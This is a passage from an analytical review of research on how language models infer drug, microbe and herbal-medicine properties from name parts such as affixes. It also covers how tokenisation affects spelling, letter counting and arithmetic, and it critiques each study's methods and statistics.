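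The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of the result. The main text reports that few affixes generalise stably and that reliability varies between models and tasks. The appendix reports "widespread stable generalization" for OLMo in both tasks, with similar trends for Qwen. Both identify the strongest cases as affixes for cancer drugs that inhibit particular proteins, such as PARP and EGFR.

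Other figures in the appendix fit the main text better, at least for multiple choice. When OLMo was given one fake name per affix, it assigned the highest probability to the affix's definition only about 33% of the time, averaged over all 653 names. A stable affix's definition should rank first for most stems, so most affixes are probably not stable in this task, though a sizeable minority could be. In the open-ended task, the model gave "yes" the higher probability for 48% of the fake names, so more affixes could be stable there. The safest conclusion is that some affixes consistently mislead these two models, while many others do so only with certain stems. A result for -cillin therefore can't be generalised to the whole list.

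### What the false answers contained

A wrong answer about a fictitious drug such as dimicillin could be pure invention or could contain true statements about another drug. Mo and colleagues took 70 replies in which models had treated a fictitious drug as real, and two annotators, one with a medical background, checked every claim. In 78.56% of the replies, at least one claim was true of a real drug. All the claims were traceable to real drugs in 31% of the replies, while 47% mixed traceable claims with fabricated ones. Another 21% contained only fabrication.

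With only 70 replies, sampling error alone gives a range of about 68% to 87%. The categories also don't distinguish a statement true of a whole class, such as that penicillins kill bacteria, from a fact about one drug, such as a trial result. But the annotators found that models often described the fictitious drug as an alias or brand name of a real one and then gave it the real drug's properties, which goes well beyond inferring a class. This error is also hard to notice, because a reader who looks up the mechanism or side effects will find that they are genuine and may not realise they belong to a different medicine.

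### Made-up microbes

Names of bacteria are also partly systematic. The first word gives the genus, a group of related species, and the second identifies the species. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each one. The names came in four types, with 50 of each:

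| Type of name | Example |
|---|---|
| Pair of English words | Amber Field |
| Invented Latin-sounding name | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species word | *Temporibacter coli* |

Each model was told to rate its knowledge of a species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real. Any other answer counted as an error. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model, and 33.6% of all answers were wrong. GPT-5 made five errors in 200 answers (2.5%).

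These rates combine four different tests. "Amber Field" barely looks like a species name, while *Mycobacterium ferrum* includes a real genus, and a microbiologist could make sound guesses about any new member of it. A model that rejected every English pair and accepted every name with a real genus would get a middling score, even though its mistakes followed a clear pattern. Errors are also milder here than in the drug experiment, because a model that wrongly claims "limited" knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* hasn't described the organism or recommended a treatment.

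A model that rejected every name would score perfectly on a test containing only invented ones, so a low error rate can come partly from a general reluctance to answer. When Münch and colleagues gave the models real species, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. GPT-5-nano's near-perfect score may therefore be partly due to a readiness to deny knowing any obscure name.

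Larger and newer models generally did better, although GPT-4o still made a moderate number of errors. In the drug experiment, larger models chose the affix's definition more often, but a difference in the tasks could explain this apparent contradiction. Münch and colleagues asked models to judge their own knowledge and told them that the name might not be real. Mo and colleagues asked what the drug was and listed non-existence as one option among four. A large model may both have learned more about what a name suggests and be better at recognising that a name is unfamiliar, and which ability affects its answer may depend on the question.

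Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one error on real bacteria that bears directly on safety. It identified all eight species in the dataset that need the strictest of the three laboratory containment levels, but it also assigned that level to *Brucella cytisi*, which needs only the lowest. Taxonomists recently moved this species from the genus *Ochrobactrum* to *Brucella*, which includes dangerous pathogens. Münch and colleagues think its relation to those pathogens misled the model. The model had only the name to go on, so the word "Brucella" probably caused the error. The inference was sensible but wrong, and it erred on the side of caution.

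### Other invented names in clinical text

Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, tested whether models could identify fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, models mistook Pokémon names for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. A model has probably read a good deal about Pokémon, so it could have used that knowledge to reject the names. The error therefore likely came from their place in a list of drugs, which makes the experiment closer to a test of context than of affixes.

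*Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on clinical decision support prompts that contained invented clinical terms. The models accepted or elaborated on the false details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The surrounding clinical text also gives each false term credibility, so without a matched version in which only the term's form changes, these rates can't show how much the form contributed.

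Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, used an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, to examine the multiple-choice exams that researchers often use to evaluate medical models. No model can have learned real facts about an organ that doesn't exist, so a score above chance would have to come from something else, such as the wording of the options or general medical reasoning. The design tests the form of the whole question, so it can show that a model can pass an exam without the knowledge the exam is meant to test, but it can't show whether the name "Glianorex" itself is the cue.

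### A fake disease with real text behind it

The case of bixonimania looks similar but has a different cause. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up the disease and planted text about it online. Language models then repeated the false information. Scientific American interviewed her in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

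Nobody had planted text about dimicillin, so a model that describes it has to extrapolate from the name. A model that describes bixonimania can repeat what it has read in training or in a web search, so its mistake may be trusting the source. An invented word can also lose its value as a test. Once a paper about dimicillin is online, later models may learn that the drug is fictitious, or may absorb the false descriptions printed as examples.

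Comparing a model's responses to "bixonimania" and to a newly invented disease name of similar form can distinguish the two kinds of error. A model that has learned the planted text should do much worse on "bixonimania" and reproduce details that appear only in that text, while one that relies on form should treat both names in much the same way.

### Would a pharmacist do the same?

The most obvious objection to the drug experiment is that WHO designed its naming system to prompt the inference the models made. A pharmacist who read "dimicillin" would also think of penicillin. New drugs keep being introduced, so neither a pharmacist nor a model can rule out that an unfamiliar name is real.

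This objection has merit for the multiple-choice results. The prompt allowed only the letter of an option as output, so models couldn't write "probably a penicillin, but I don't know this drug". A model that chose the affix's definition might have been making a reasonable guess or expressing a false belief, and we can't tell which from the letter alone.

Even the open-ended results may count some careful answers as errors. The judge's instructions were to mark a reply as accepting the drug if it discussed the name in a medical context. A reply that said "the ending suggests a penicillin, but I can't confirm that this drug exists" could therefore count as acceptance. The separate check for expressed doubt helps here, because it counted any reply that presented an inference from the name as uncertain. Mo and colleagues report these percentages for three models, covering only the replies that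 accepted the name:

| Model | Doubt about fake names | Doubt about nonsense names | Doubt about real drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Meditron3 | 33.6% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| OLMo | 27.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Most acceptances expressed no doubt. The paper gives the share as 66% to 98% for fake and nonsense names, but it also reports 100% for the nonsense names Gemini accepted. Gemini and Meditron3 expressed doubt more often about real drugs than about fake ones, so treating their hedging as a warning sign would mislead a reader.

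These percentages also show roughly how much of the error rate remains after allowing for the pharmacist objection. Even if we generously excuse every accepting reply that contained any doubt, OLMo still accepted about 28% of the fake names as real drugs without qualification, and Meditron3 accepted about 47%.

Asking models for a reason didn't reliably reveal the inference either. In another multiple-choice test, Mo and colleagues asked models to explain their choices for 70 fake drug names, using affixes that seemed to influence the models strongly. OLMo chose the affix's definition 26 times and mentioned the affix in 12 of its explanations. Qwen chose it 41 times and mentioned the affix in 8, and Meditron3 chose it 42 times and mentioned the affix in 2.

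Mo and colleagues suggest that people might infer the class cautiously, but they didn't test any people. Hofmann and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did make human comparisons, but on everyday language, where a wrong intuition about "pepulative" does no harm. A fair comparison for drug names would ask pharmacists the same open-ended questions without a reference book, and would score the guess about the drug's class separately from the claim that the drug exists. Without those results, the experiment can't show whether models trust an affix more than professionals do. It does show that these models often present what can only be a guess as established fact, which would be an error from a pharmacist too.

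## Separating the ending from the knowledge in real drug names

Most people who ask a model about a medicine ask about a real one, and a correct answer may come from facts about the drug or from the ending of its name. Mo and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing each half of a real name in turn and measuring how much of the model's response remained.

### Four versions of one name

The design crosses two choices: keep or replace the stem, and keep or replace the affix. For ampicillin it would give names like these:

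| | Real affix | Invented affix |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem | ampicillin | ampiglimto |
| Invented stem | dimicillin | dimiglimto |

If a model responds to "dimicillin" almost as strongly as to "ampicillin", the ending "-cillin" is enough to produce the response. If the response disappears when either half of the name changes, it depends on the whole name.

The researchers made ten sets of replacements for each of their 653 real drugs. For every name they recorded one probability, p. In the multiple-choice task, p is the probability the model gives to the definition matching the real affix, out of four options. In the open-ended task, p is the probability of "yes" rather than "no".

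The total signal is the difference between the model's response to the real name and its response to the nonsense name:

total signal = p(real name) − p(neither part real)

Three scores divide up that signal:

affix score = [p(affix only) − p(neither)] / total signal

stem score = [p(stem only) − p(neither)] / total signal

holistic score = [p(real name) − p(affix only) − p(stem only) + p(neither)] / total signal

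Suppose a model gives 0.90 for the real name, 0.70 when only the affix is real, 0.20 when only the stem is real, and 0.10 for the nonsense name. The total signal is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The affix alone adds 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so its score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The stem alone adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so its score is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. The holistic numerator is 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the holistic score is also 0.125.

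Statisticians call that last numerator an interaction. If the effects of the two halves added up, the real name would get 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.80. The model gives it 0.90, and the extra 0.10 appears only when the right stem and the right affix occur together. One would expect roughly this pattern from knowledge attached to the whole name.

The three scores always add up to 1, but they aren't ordinary shares, because a score can be negative or exceed 1. For example, if the real name gets 0.50, the affix alone 0.80, the stem alone 0.15 and the nonsense name 0.10, then the affix score is 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 and the holistic score is −0.875. In this case, the model applies the class definition more readily to an invented drug with the real affix than to the real drug.

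Averaging can also inflate a score, because Mo and colleagues calculate the ratio for each set and then average the ten results. If nine sets have an affix score of 0.75, but in the tenth the total signal is 0.02 and the affix adds 0.20, the tenth set scores 10 and raises the average to about 1.7. A score well above 1 may therefore come from a single set whose total signal is close to zero.

A more basic limit is that a high affix score can't show that the model knew nothing else about the drug. It measures only whether the ending would have been enough to answer. A pharmacist who knew everything about ampicillin would also get a high affix score for it, because they would still pick "penicillin" for dimicillin in a multiple-choice test.

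The holistic score also doesn't capture all knowledge of a drug. A model might recognise ampicillin from either half, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. Its holistic score would be about −0.88, because either half is nearly enough to identify the drug and seeing both adds almost nothing.

### What the three models responded to

Mo and colleagues applied the scores to OLMo, Qwen and Meditron3, the version of Qwen with extra medical training. They put a drug in a "no signal" group if its average total signal across the ten sets, minus one standard deviation, was 0.1 or less. They put every other drug in the group with its highest score, or in a mixed group if its top two scores were less than 0.1 apart.

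| Model and task | Affix-driven | Holistic | Stem-driven or mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 (18%) | 115 (18%) | 34 (5%) | 384 (59%) |
| OLMo, open-ended | 80 (12%) | 172 (26%) | 67 (10%) | 334 (51%) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 (32%) | 157 (24%) | 40 (6%) | 250 (38%) |
| Qwen, open-ended | 110 (17%) | 187 (29%) | 98 (15%) | 258 (40%) |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 (31%) | 152 (23%) | 55 (8%) | 242 (37%) |
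| Meditron3, open-ended | 39 (6%) | 97 (15%) | 43 (7%) | 474 (73%) |

For OLMo, 12% to 18% of the drugs were affix-driven, depending on the task, and 51% to 59% gave no reliable signal. Among the drugs that did give a reliable signal, the affix was the main source for about half in multiple choice (45% to 51%) and about a quarter in the open-ended task (22% to 28%).

Mo and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. The wrong definitions in the multiple-choice task come from unrelated drugs, so knowing the drug's class is enough to choose the right definition, while judging a treatment takes more specific knowledge. The wording may also matter, because "Is dimiglimto effective and appropriate for treating pneumonia?" already invites a "yes", so the affix can add less. In either case, "affix-driven" describes how a model responds to a drug in one kind of question, and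 the same drug may fall into another group when the question changes.

Medical training made almost no difference to the multiple-choice results. For Meditron3, 204 drugs were affix-driven and 152 were holistic, compared with 206 and 157 for the model it was trained from. By this measure, the extra training added very little knowledge of individual drugs.

The groups don't depend much on the exact cut-offs. Among drugs with a signal, affix-driven and holistic drugs remained the two main groups when the researchers moved the no-signal threshold between 0.05 and 0.20. The proportions were also stable when they varied the required gap between the top two scores from 0.05 to 0.30.

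As a second check, the researchers replaced each real drug name with the version that has an invented stem and reran the whole procedure. In multiple choice, 58% to 70% of the affix-driven drugs stayed affix-driven, while 74% to 82% of the holistic ones lost their signal, as the theory predicts. In the open-ended task, however, all 653 invented names ended up in the no-signal group for all three models. Mo and colleagues read this as evidence that recognition in the open-ended task depends on the stem, but that is hard to reconcile with calling 80 of OLMo's drugs in that task affix-driven. If the affix had produced the response to those drugs, at least some of their invented counterparts should have kept a signal. This makes the open-ended groups less trustworthy than the multiple-choice ones.

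### A good score either way

The next table gives accuracy on the real drugs. Multiple-choice accuracy is how often the model gave the right definition the highest probability. Open-ended accuracy is how often the model treated the drug as real in its written answer.

| Model and task | Affix-driven | Holistic | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 86.6% | 88.2% | 23.8% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 92.8% | 93.2% | 21.0% |
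| Meditron3, multiple choice | 91.6% | 93.9% | 37.6% |
| OLMo, open-ended | 58.8% | 69.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen, open-ended | 81.7% | 85.0% | 62.4% |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 82.1% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

In multiple choice, accuracy on the affix-driven drugs is almost as high as on the holistic ones. When Qwen wrote out the letter of its answer, it scored slightly higher on the affix-driven drugs, at 80.1% against 78.8%. An examiner who saw only these scores could not tell which drugs the model knew and which it had classified by their endings.

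The open-ended gap is wider, and Mo and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the specific drug is a sounder basis for an answer. OLMo's 11-point gap is weak evidence, because with 80 drugs in one group and 172 in the other, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly −2 to 24 points. Qwen's gap of about 3 points could easily be chance. Meditron3's 17-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, although it rests on only 39 affix-driven drugs.

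The no-signal drugs have low multiple-choice scores partly because of how the drugs were sorted. Accuracy and total signal come from the same probabilities, and a drug whose correct definition gets a low probability can hardly have a large total signal. The low scores are therefore not independent evidence that the group names are accurate.

"Accuracy" in the open-ended task measures only whether an answer discusses the drug in a medical context. An answer can describe the wrong mechanism, give a false warning and recommend against a suitable drug, and still count as correct.

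### Is "no signal" the same as ignorance?

The strongest claim is about the largest group, the 51% to 59% of drugs. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a post from Ai2, which develops OLMo, says that for these drugs the model "showed no real sign of knowing a particular drug". It adds that OLMo's answer to the real name was barely different from its answer to a made-up one.

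The rule is stricter than that description because it requires the difference to be consistent as well as large. For example, a drug with an average total signal of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.22 falls into the no-signal group, because 0.30 − 0.22 is only 0.08, even though the model responds to the drug's real name much more strongly than to most of the nonsense names.

A drug can also fail because the nonsense name scores too high. In the open-ended task, 474 drugs fell into the no-signal group for Meditron3, but the model treated 83.3% of them as real medicines. It tended to accept any name, real or not, so a real name could score only slightly higher than a nonsense one. A drug could therefore show no signal even if the model had detailed knowledge of it.

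For OLMo in multiple choice, lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation. It gave the right definition the highest probability for only 23.8% of its no-signal drugs, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Its open-ended answers are harder to interpret. When the groups are weighted by size, OLMo treated about 55% of all the real drugs as real, compared with 39% of the fake ones. Qwen distinguished them much better, with rates of about 74% and 36%. OLMo therefore often failed to recognise real drugs, but the smaller gap between its rates for real and fake drugs could come from poor knowledge, a tendency to reject unfamiliar names, or both.

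The choice of drugs affects the percentages too. Each affix is represented by one drug, so an obscure affix counts as much as a common one such as -olol. Patients ask about common medicines far more often than rare ones, and OLMo's holistic scores tend to be higher for drugs mentioned more in its training text. The share of real questions about no-signal drugs is therefore probably lower than 51%, though nobody has measured it.

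The biggest limitation is that all three models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The method needs the probabilities behind each answer, which the companies with the most capable models often don't release. Current systems have learned more pharmacology. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit on 99 problems drawn from medicinal chemistry research. But those problems supply molecular structures and experimental results, so a high score doesn't show what the model would do with only a drug's name. A larger model should know more individual drugs and also more affixes, and we can't infer from small models which would influence its answers more.

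### Facts from the wrong drug

Classifying a drug by its ending does little harm if the answer stops at the class. The danger is that the model goes on to supply details that belong to a relative. Mo and colleagues illustrate this with four of OLMo's open-ended answers:

| Drug | Affix score | Holistic score | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antazoline | 2.27 | −1.52 | Mechanism taken from naphazoline |
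| Seliciclib | 1.43 | −0.52 | Targets, trials and results taken from other -ciclib drugs |
| Minocycline | 0.21 | 0.76 | Correct |
| Zolpidem | 0.13 | 1.22 | Correct |

Antazoline's affix score suggests that in at least one of the ten sets, OLMo favored "yes" more strongly for an invented name ending in -azoline than for antazoline, but the score doesn't show that this was typical. OLMo's written answer described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels and does nothing about the underlying allergy. It recommended antihistamines such as cetirizine for allergic conjunctivitis and warned people with high blood pressure against using antazoline.

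Antazoline is an antihistamine. CISMeF's *Antazoline*, an entry in a medical catalogue from Rouen University Hospital, describes it as blocking the histamine H1 receptor and so preventing typical allergic symptoms. OLMo had therefore advised the patient both to avoid an antihistamine and to take one.

The ambiguous ending is an obvious possible cause of the model's error. The drug list in *International Nonproprietary Names (INNs)* even describes the group as "antazoline derivatives", so the model was wrong about the drug used to describe the whole group. Another possible cause is that antazoline is sold in combination with -azoline drugs that narrow blood vessels. According to Unilexicon's *Antazoline*, eye drops that contain antazoline usually combine it with one such drug, naphazoline, and CISMeF's *antazoline, xylometazoline drug combination* lists a product that pairs it with another.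 Text about these products would often mention both drugs and their effects in the same sentence, so a model trained on it could mix them up even if their names had nothing in common.

The scores can't separate these explanations because they come from the probability of "yes", and the mechanism appears only in the written answer. To test whether the ending is the cause, one could compare antazoline with drugs that appear just as often beside a partner from another class but don't share that partner's ending.

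OLMo gave a worse answer when asked whether seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, is effective against lung cancer. It replied mostly about breast cancer, describing large trials in which seliciclib, combined with the hormone drug letrozole, delayed the disease in postmenopausal women. It called one of these trials "MONALISA", which is very close to MONALEESA, the name of a series of ribociclib trials. It also suggested combining seliciclib with ribociclib, and concluded that seliciclib can be effective for selected patients with advanced breast cancer.

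Not all of these errors can come from the affix, though. OLMo gave ABT-199 as another name for seliciclib, but ABT-199 is venetoclax, a leukaemia drug whose name doesn't end in -ciclib.

The two "correct" answers are better but still flawed. OLMo's output correctly described zolpidem as promoting sleep by enhancing the effects of GABA, a chemical messenger in the brain, but it also gave "Zolpimistine" as the name of an extended-release version. That name is apparently a garbled form of Zolpimist, a mouth spray.

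These four hand-picked answers can't show that such errors are more common for affix-driven drugs than for holistic ones, as they would need to be for the affix score to be a useful warning. Testing this would take a random sample of answers from each group, with a pharmacist checking every claim without knowing which group it came from.

### Explanations seldom mention the ending

Mo and colleagues asked models to explain their choices for invented drug names, and also for the affix-driven real drugs behind those names, 70 for each model. Two people independently marked whether each explanation cited the affix, and they disagreed on only one case.

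| Model | Real drug: chose the class definition | Of these, cited the affix | Invented stem: chose the class definition | Of these, cited the affix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

For the real drugs, the models cited the affix in 7 of 172 explanations, or about 4%. Mo and colleagues interpret the explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations. The results for real drugs don't establish that, because a model may also know the drug, and a doctor who knows ampicillin would probably say "ampicillin is a penicillin antibiotic" without mentioning the ending.

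The invented names are better evidence because the affix is their only informative part. Meditron3 hardly ever cited the affix even for these names. But OLMo cited it in 5% of its explanations for real drugs and 46% of those for invented ones, so its explanations were at least related to the evidence it had. A mention of the affix is therefore a useful hint that the model is guessing, but a model that doesn't mention it may still be guessing.

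### Snow tablets without snow

Names mislead in a different way in traditional Chinese medicine, where many products contain a mixture of herbs and are named after an ingredient, a purpose or an image. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. For *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), Li, Cai and colleagues drew 220 medicines at random from China's official pharmacopoeia and asked eight models to list the ingredients of each. Every model got most of the lists wrong.

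One common mistake was to read the name literally. BianCang, a model trained on Chinese medical text, gave saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules. The capsules also contain nine ingredients that the name doesn't mention, including honeysuckle flowers, mint oil and liquorice.

Another was to fall back on familiar herbs. BianCang listed liquorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the medicines contain it, so at least 98 answers included it wrongly. It overused every herb that appears in more than a tenth of the medicines and often left out the rare ones. This looks like the effect of a strong prior, because liquorice is a reasonable guess when there is nothing else to go on. Yet BianCang omitted liquorice from the saiga horn capsules, which do contain it, so the literal name seems to have overridden the usual guess there.

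HuatuoGPT2, another medical model, listed ten ingredients for Xinnaojian Tablets, whose name means roughly "heart and brain health". The tablets' only ingredient is tea leaves. When the researchers asked whether it was tea, the model answered no and repeated its list. Other answers repeated the same herbs again and again.

Li and colleagues also gave the models a yes-or-no test on a complete ingredient list for each medicine, after replacing half the ingredients in 110 of the 220 lists. Four models answered "yes" every time, so they scored 50% without needing any knowledge of the medicines. DeepSeek-R1-7B did best, at 71%. It never accepted a false list, but it rejected 58% of the true ones.

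Li and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models rely primarily on names. They give examples of literal reading but don't report how often it happened, and neither the surplus liquorice nor the constant "yes" depends on what a medicine is called. The models are also old and mostly small (GPT-3.5-Turbo and seven systems with 7 or 8 billion parameters), so the figure of 153 can't be used to predict how a current model would answer.

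The study also lacks the altered names that make the drug experiment informative. Without them, a literal answer could come either from reading the name or from a partly memorized recipe in which the named herb is the best-known ingredient. Replacing "Saiga Horn" with another animal or plant, and checking whether the new ingredient appears in the answer, would distinguish the two.

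## Experiments on tokenisation and spelling

Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so a drug name that looks regular to a reader may be split into irregular pieces. The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that these splits determine how heavily a model relies on an ending such as -cillin, or that a better tokeniser would solve much of the problem. Tokenisation does affect other tasks, such as counting letters and adding long numbers.

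### How a tokeniser cuts words and numbers

Most current models split text using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The method starts with a large sample of text split into single characters (strictly, bytes). It then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit. To split a new word, it applies the same joins in the same order.

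Suppose a tokeniser has learned only eight joins, which produce, in order, "in", "ll", "ill", "pill", "illin", "cillin", "am" and "pi". It tokenises "pill" by joining the two l's, then adding the i and then the p, so the whole word becomes one token. It tokenises "ampicillin" by making "in" and "ill", joining them into "illin", adding the c to make "cillin", and then making "am" and "pi".

| Text | Tokens |
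|---|---|
| pill | pill |
| ampicillin | am, pi, cillin |
| ampicilin (misspelled) | am, pi, c, i, l, in |

The misspelled name has no double l, so the tokeniser can't produce the token "ill" or any token that contains it. Leaving out one letter doubles the number of tokens and removes the token for the affix.

Real tokenisers have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but they are just as sensitive to small changes. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but splits the same word with an apostrophe in front into "'s", "tr", "aw" and "berry". The more common word "apple" has 11 tokens of its own, for variants that differ in features such as capitalisation. The model receives "berry" as a single number, which doesn't show that the token contains two r's.

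Digits have a similar problem. The tokeniser of Llama 3.1 groups them in threes from the left, so 1250 becomes "125" and "0". If the decimal point is a separate token, 125.0 becomes "125", "." and "0". The two sequences then differ by a single token, although a dose of 1250 mg is ten times a dose of 125.0 mg. The model can detect the difference, but it has to use the later tokens to determine the value of "125".

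Zheng and colleagues tested whether the grouping of digits matters by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model got 36.5% right with the usual grouping. It got 70.2% right, without further training, when they grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas. Grouping from the right means that the last group always counts ones and the group before it always counts thousands, however long the number is. This shows that the split itself can cause errors, but the test used whole numbers much longer than those in a typical dose.

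### Recovering the letters inside a token

Models can often spell a token they have received only as a number. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models a few examples of spelled-out words, followed by a single token of at least five letters to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens perfectly, and Amber, a model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86%. Each model was tested on a different set of tokens, so these scores can't be used to rank the models. All four models gave the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time, but did worse on later letters.

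Hiraoka and Inui looked inside the models to find where this knowledge comes from. A model first turns each token's number into a long list of values, called an embedding, and then transforms that list in stages called layers. They trained small classifiers to predict each letter from the embedding alone. For three of the models, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell steadily for later letters. Classifiers given values from later layers were much more accurate. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose sharply a little before the middle of the network.

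Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the later layers reconstruct most of the spelling. But the model had already written the earlier letters when the classifier predicted the next one. After "t o", the letter "k" is easier to guess for "token" than it would be from the embedding alone. The last layers also have to contain the next letter in some form, since the model is about to write it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when the model assembles its answer than about where it stores the spelling.

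### Why counting the letters in "strawberry" failed

For a time, even the largest models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has to know that these contain one, zero and two r's, and then add them. Tokenisation, the usual explanation for the mistake, seems to be only part of the cause.

Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to count the most common letter in each of 1,001 words or fragments that are normally single tokens. The model got 66.5% right with the usual tokens and 73.5% right when they split the input into letters. So hiding the letters inside larger tokens caused some of the errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the items wrong when every letter had its own token.

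Another part of the explanation is that some models hardly count at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same count, usually one, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. A strong prior would produce a fixed answer of "one", because most letters that appear in a word appear only once.

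A poorly designed test can reward that habit. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a counting test whose score to beat was 61.1% when words were matched only for length. The final version used words of six to nine letters with the same amount of letter repetition, and equal numbers of items for answers of one, two and three. Always giving the most common answer then scored only 27.1%, but a predictor given only the set of letters in each word still reached 40.4%, so a model can beat guessing on a carefully balanced test without counting anything.

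The original "strawberry" question is also a weak test because it became famous, and the answer may now be in a model's training data. Rabe and colleagues note that many models have improved on it, while small variants still cause errors in recent ones, but their evidence is a handful of examples. They propose building spelling information into the embeddings, which is one of several possible remedies.

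Current small and medium-sized models do much better on a related task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on counting the characters in a string. With four worked examples, three sizes of Qwen3.5 scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%, from smallest to largest. Without examples or written reasoning, the models' accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning switched on, it fell from 100% to 75%.

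Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to tokens that pack several letters together. Their best evidence comes from comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenisers split the random strings into shorter tokens, of about 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 cases where scores differed significantly. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because no model has seen most of the random strings.

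But the fall from 97.7% to 46.2% is weaker evidence of a tokenisation effect than it appears, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer, and the letters in longer words are harder to count however the words are tokenised. Single-token words give a model the least direct information about their letters, yet the models did best on them. Isolating the effect of tokenisation would require comparing words of equal length that have different numbers of tokens.

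Reasoning can get round this problem, because a model that writes out a word letter by letter turns hidden letters into separate tokens, which it can then count. This may be why reasoning nearly eliminated errors in the small letter-counting test described earlier. But it doesn't help with every task. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on (88.6%) than off (95.2%). In the hardest task, models had to return the text between two character positions in a passage of 200 to 500 words, and none got more than 6.75% right. Larni and colleagues did not test closed frontier models, which may do better.

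### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

The tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other splits. In retokenisation, researchers can give a model one of these other splits instead. The spelling and meaning stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the split.

Zheng and colleagues gave three models 20 standard tests in this form. One version split the text at random into smaller pieces than usual, and the other split it into single characters. The figures below show the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

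| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is remarkable because the models had trained only on text split into tokens the usual way. OLMo did far worse in some cases than its average suggests. On an easy science test, its score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the questions were split into characters.

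Models learn to respond sensibly to oddly split text when they are trained to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues found that models without that training gave garbled answers such as "I aam glade tio hear". They argue that both kinds of model grasp the meaning but treat the odd splits as misspellings. A model that only continues text imitates the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-trained model has learned that its reply need not match the user's style.

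Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, investigated how models cope with text split into single characters. They split questions this way and examined the model's internal state at each character. For each state, they listed the five vocabulary tokens it most resembled, then measured what share of the original tokens appeared in any of the lists. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% of the original tokens in Gemma-2-9B, 51% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 56% to 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

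Finding a token in the internal state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of each state that pointed towards the original token, starting at different layers. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers, but hardly changed when they started late. In a second experiment, they blocked information from passing between characters of the same original token. Doing this in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy. These results are good evidence that the models put the words back together early on and then use them to answer.

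However, the amount of recovery doesn't predict robustness across model families. On the easy science test, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens but lost 35.8 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% and lost only 2.3 points. Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points, which left it at about the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues found that recovery in the early layers tracks robustness within a family of models, but they couldn't explain the differences between families.

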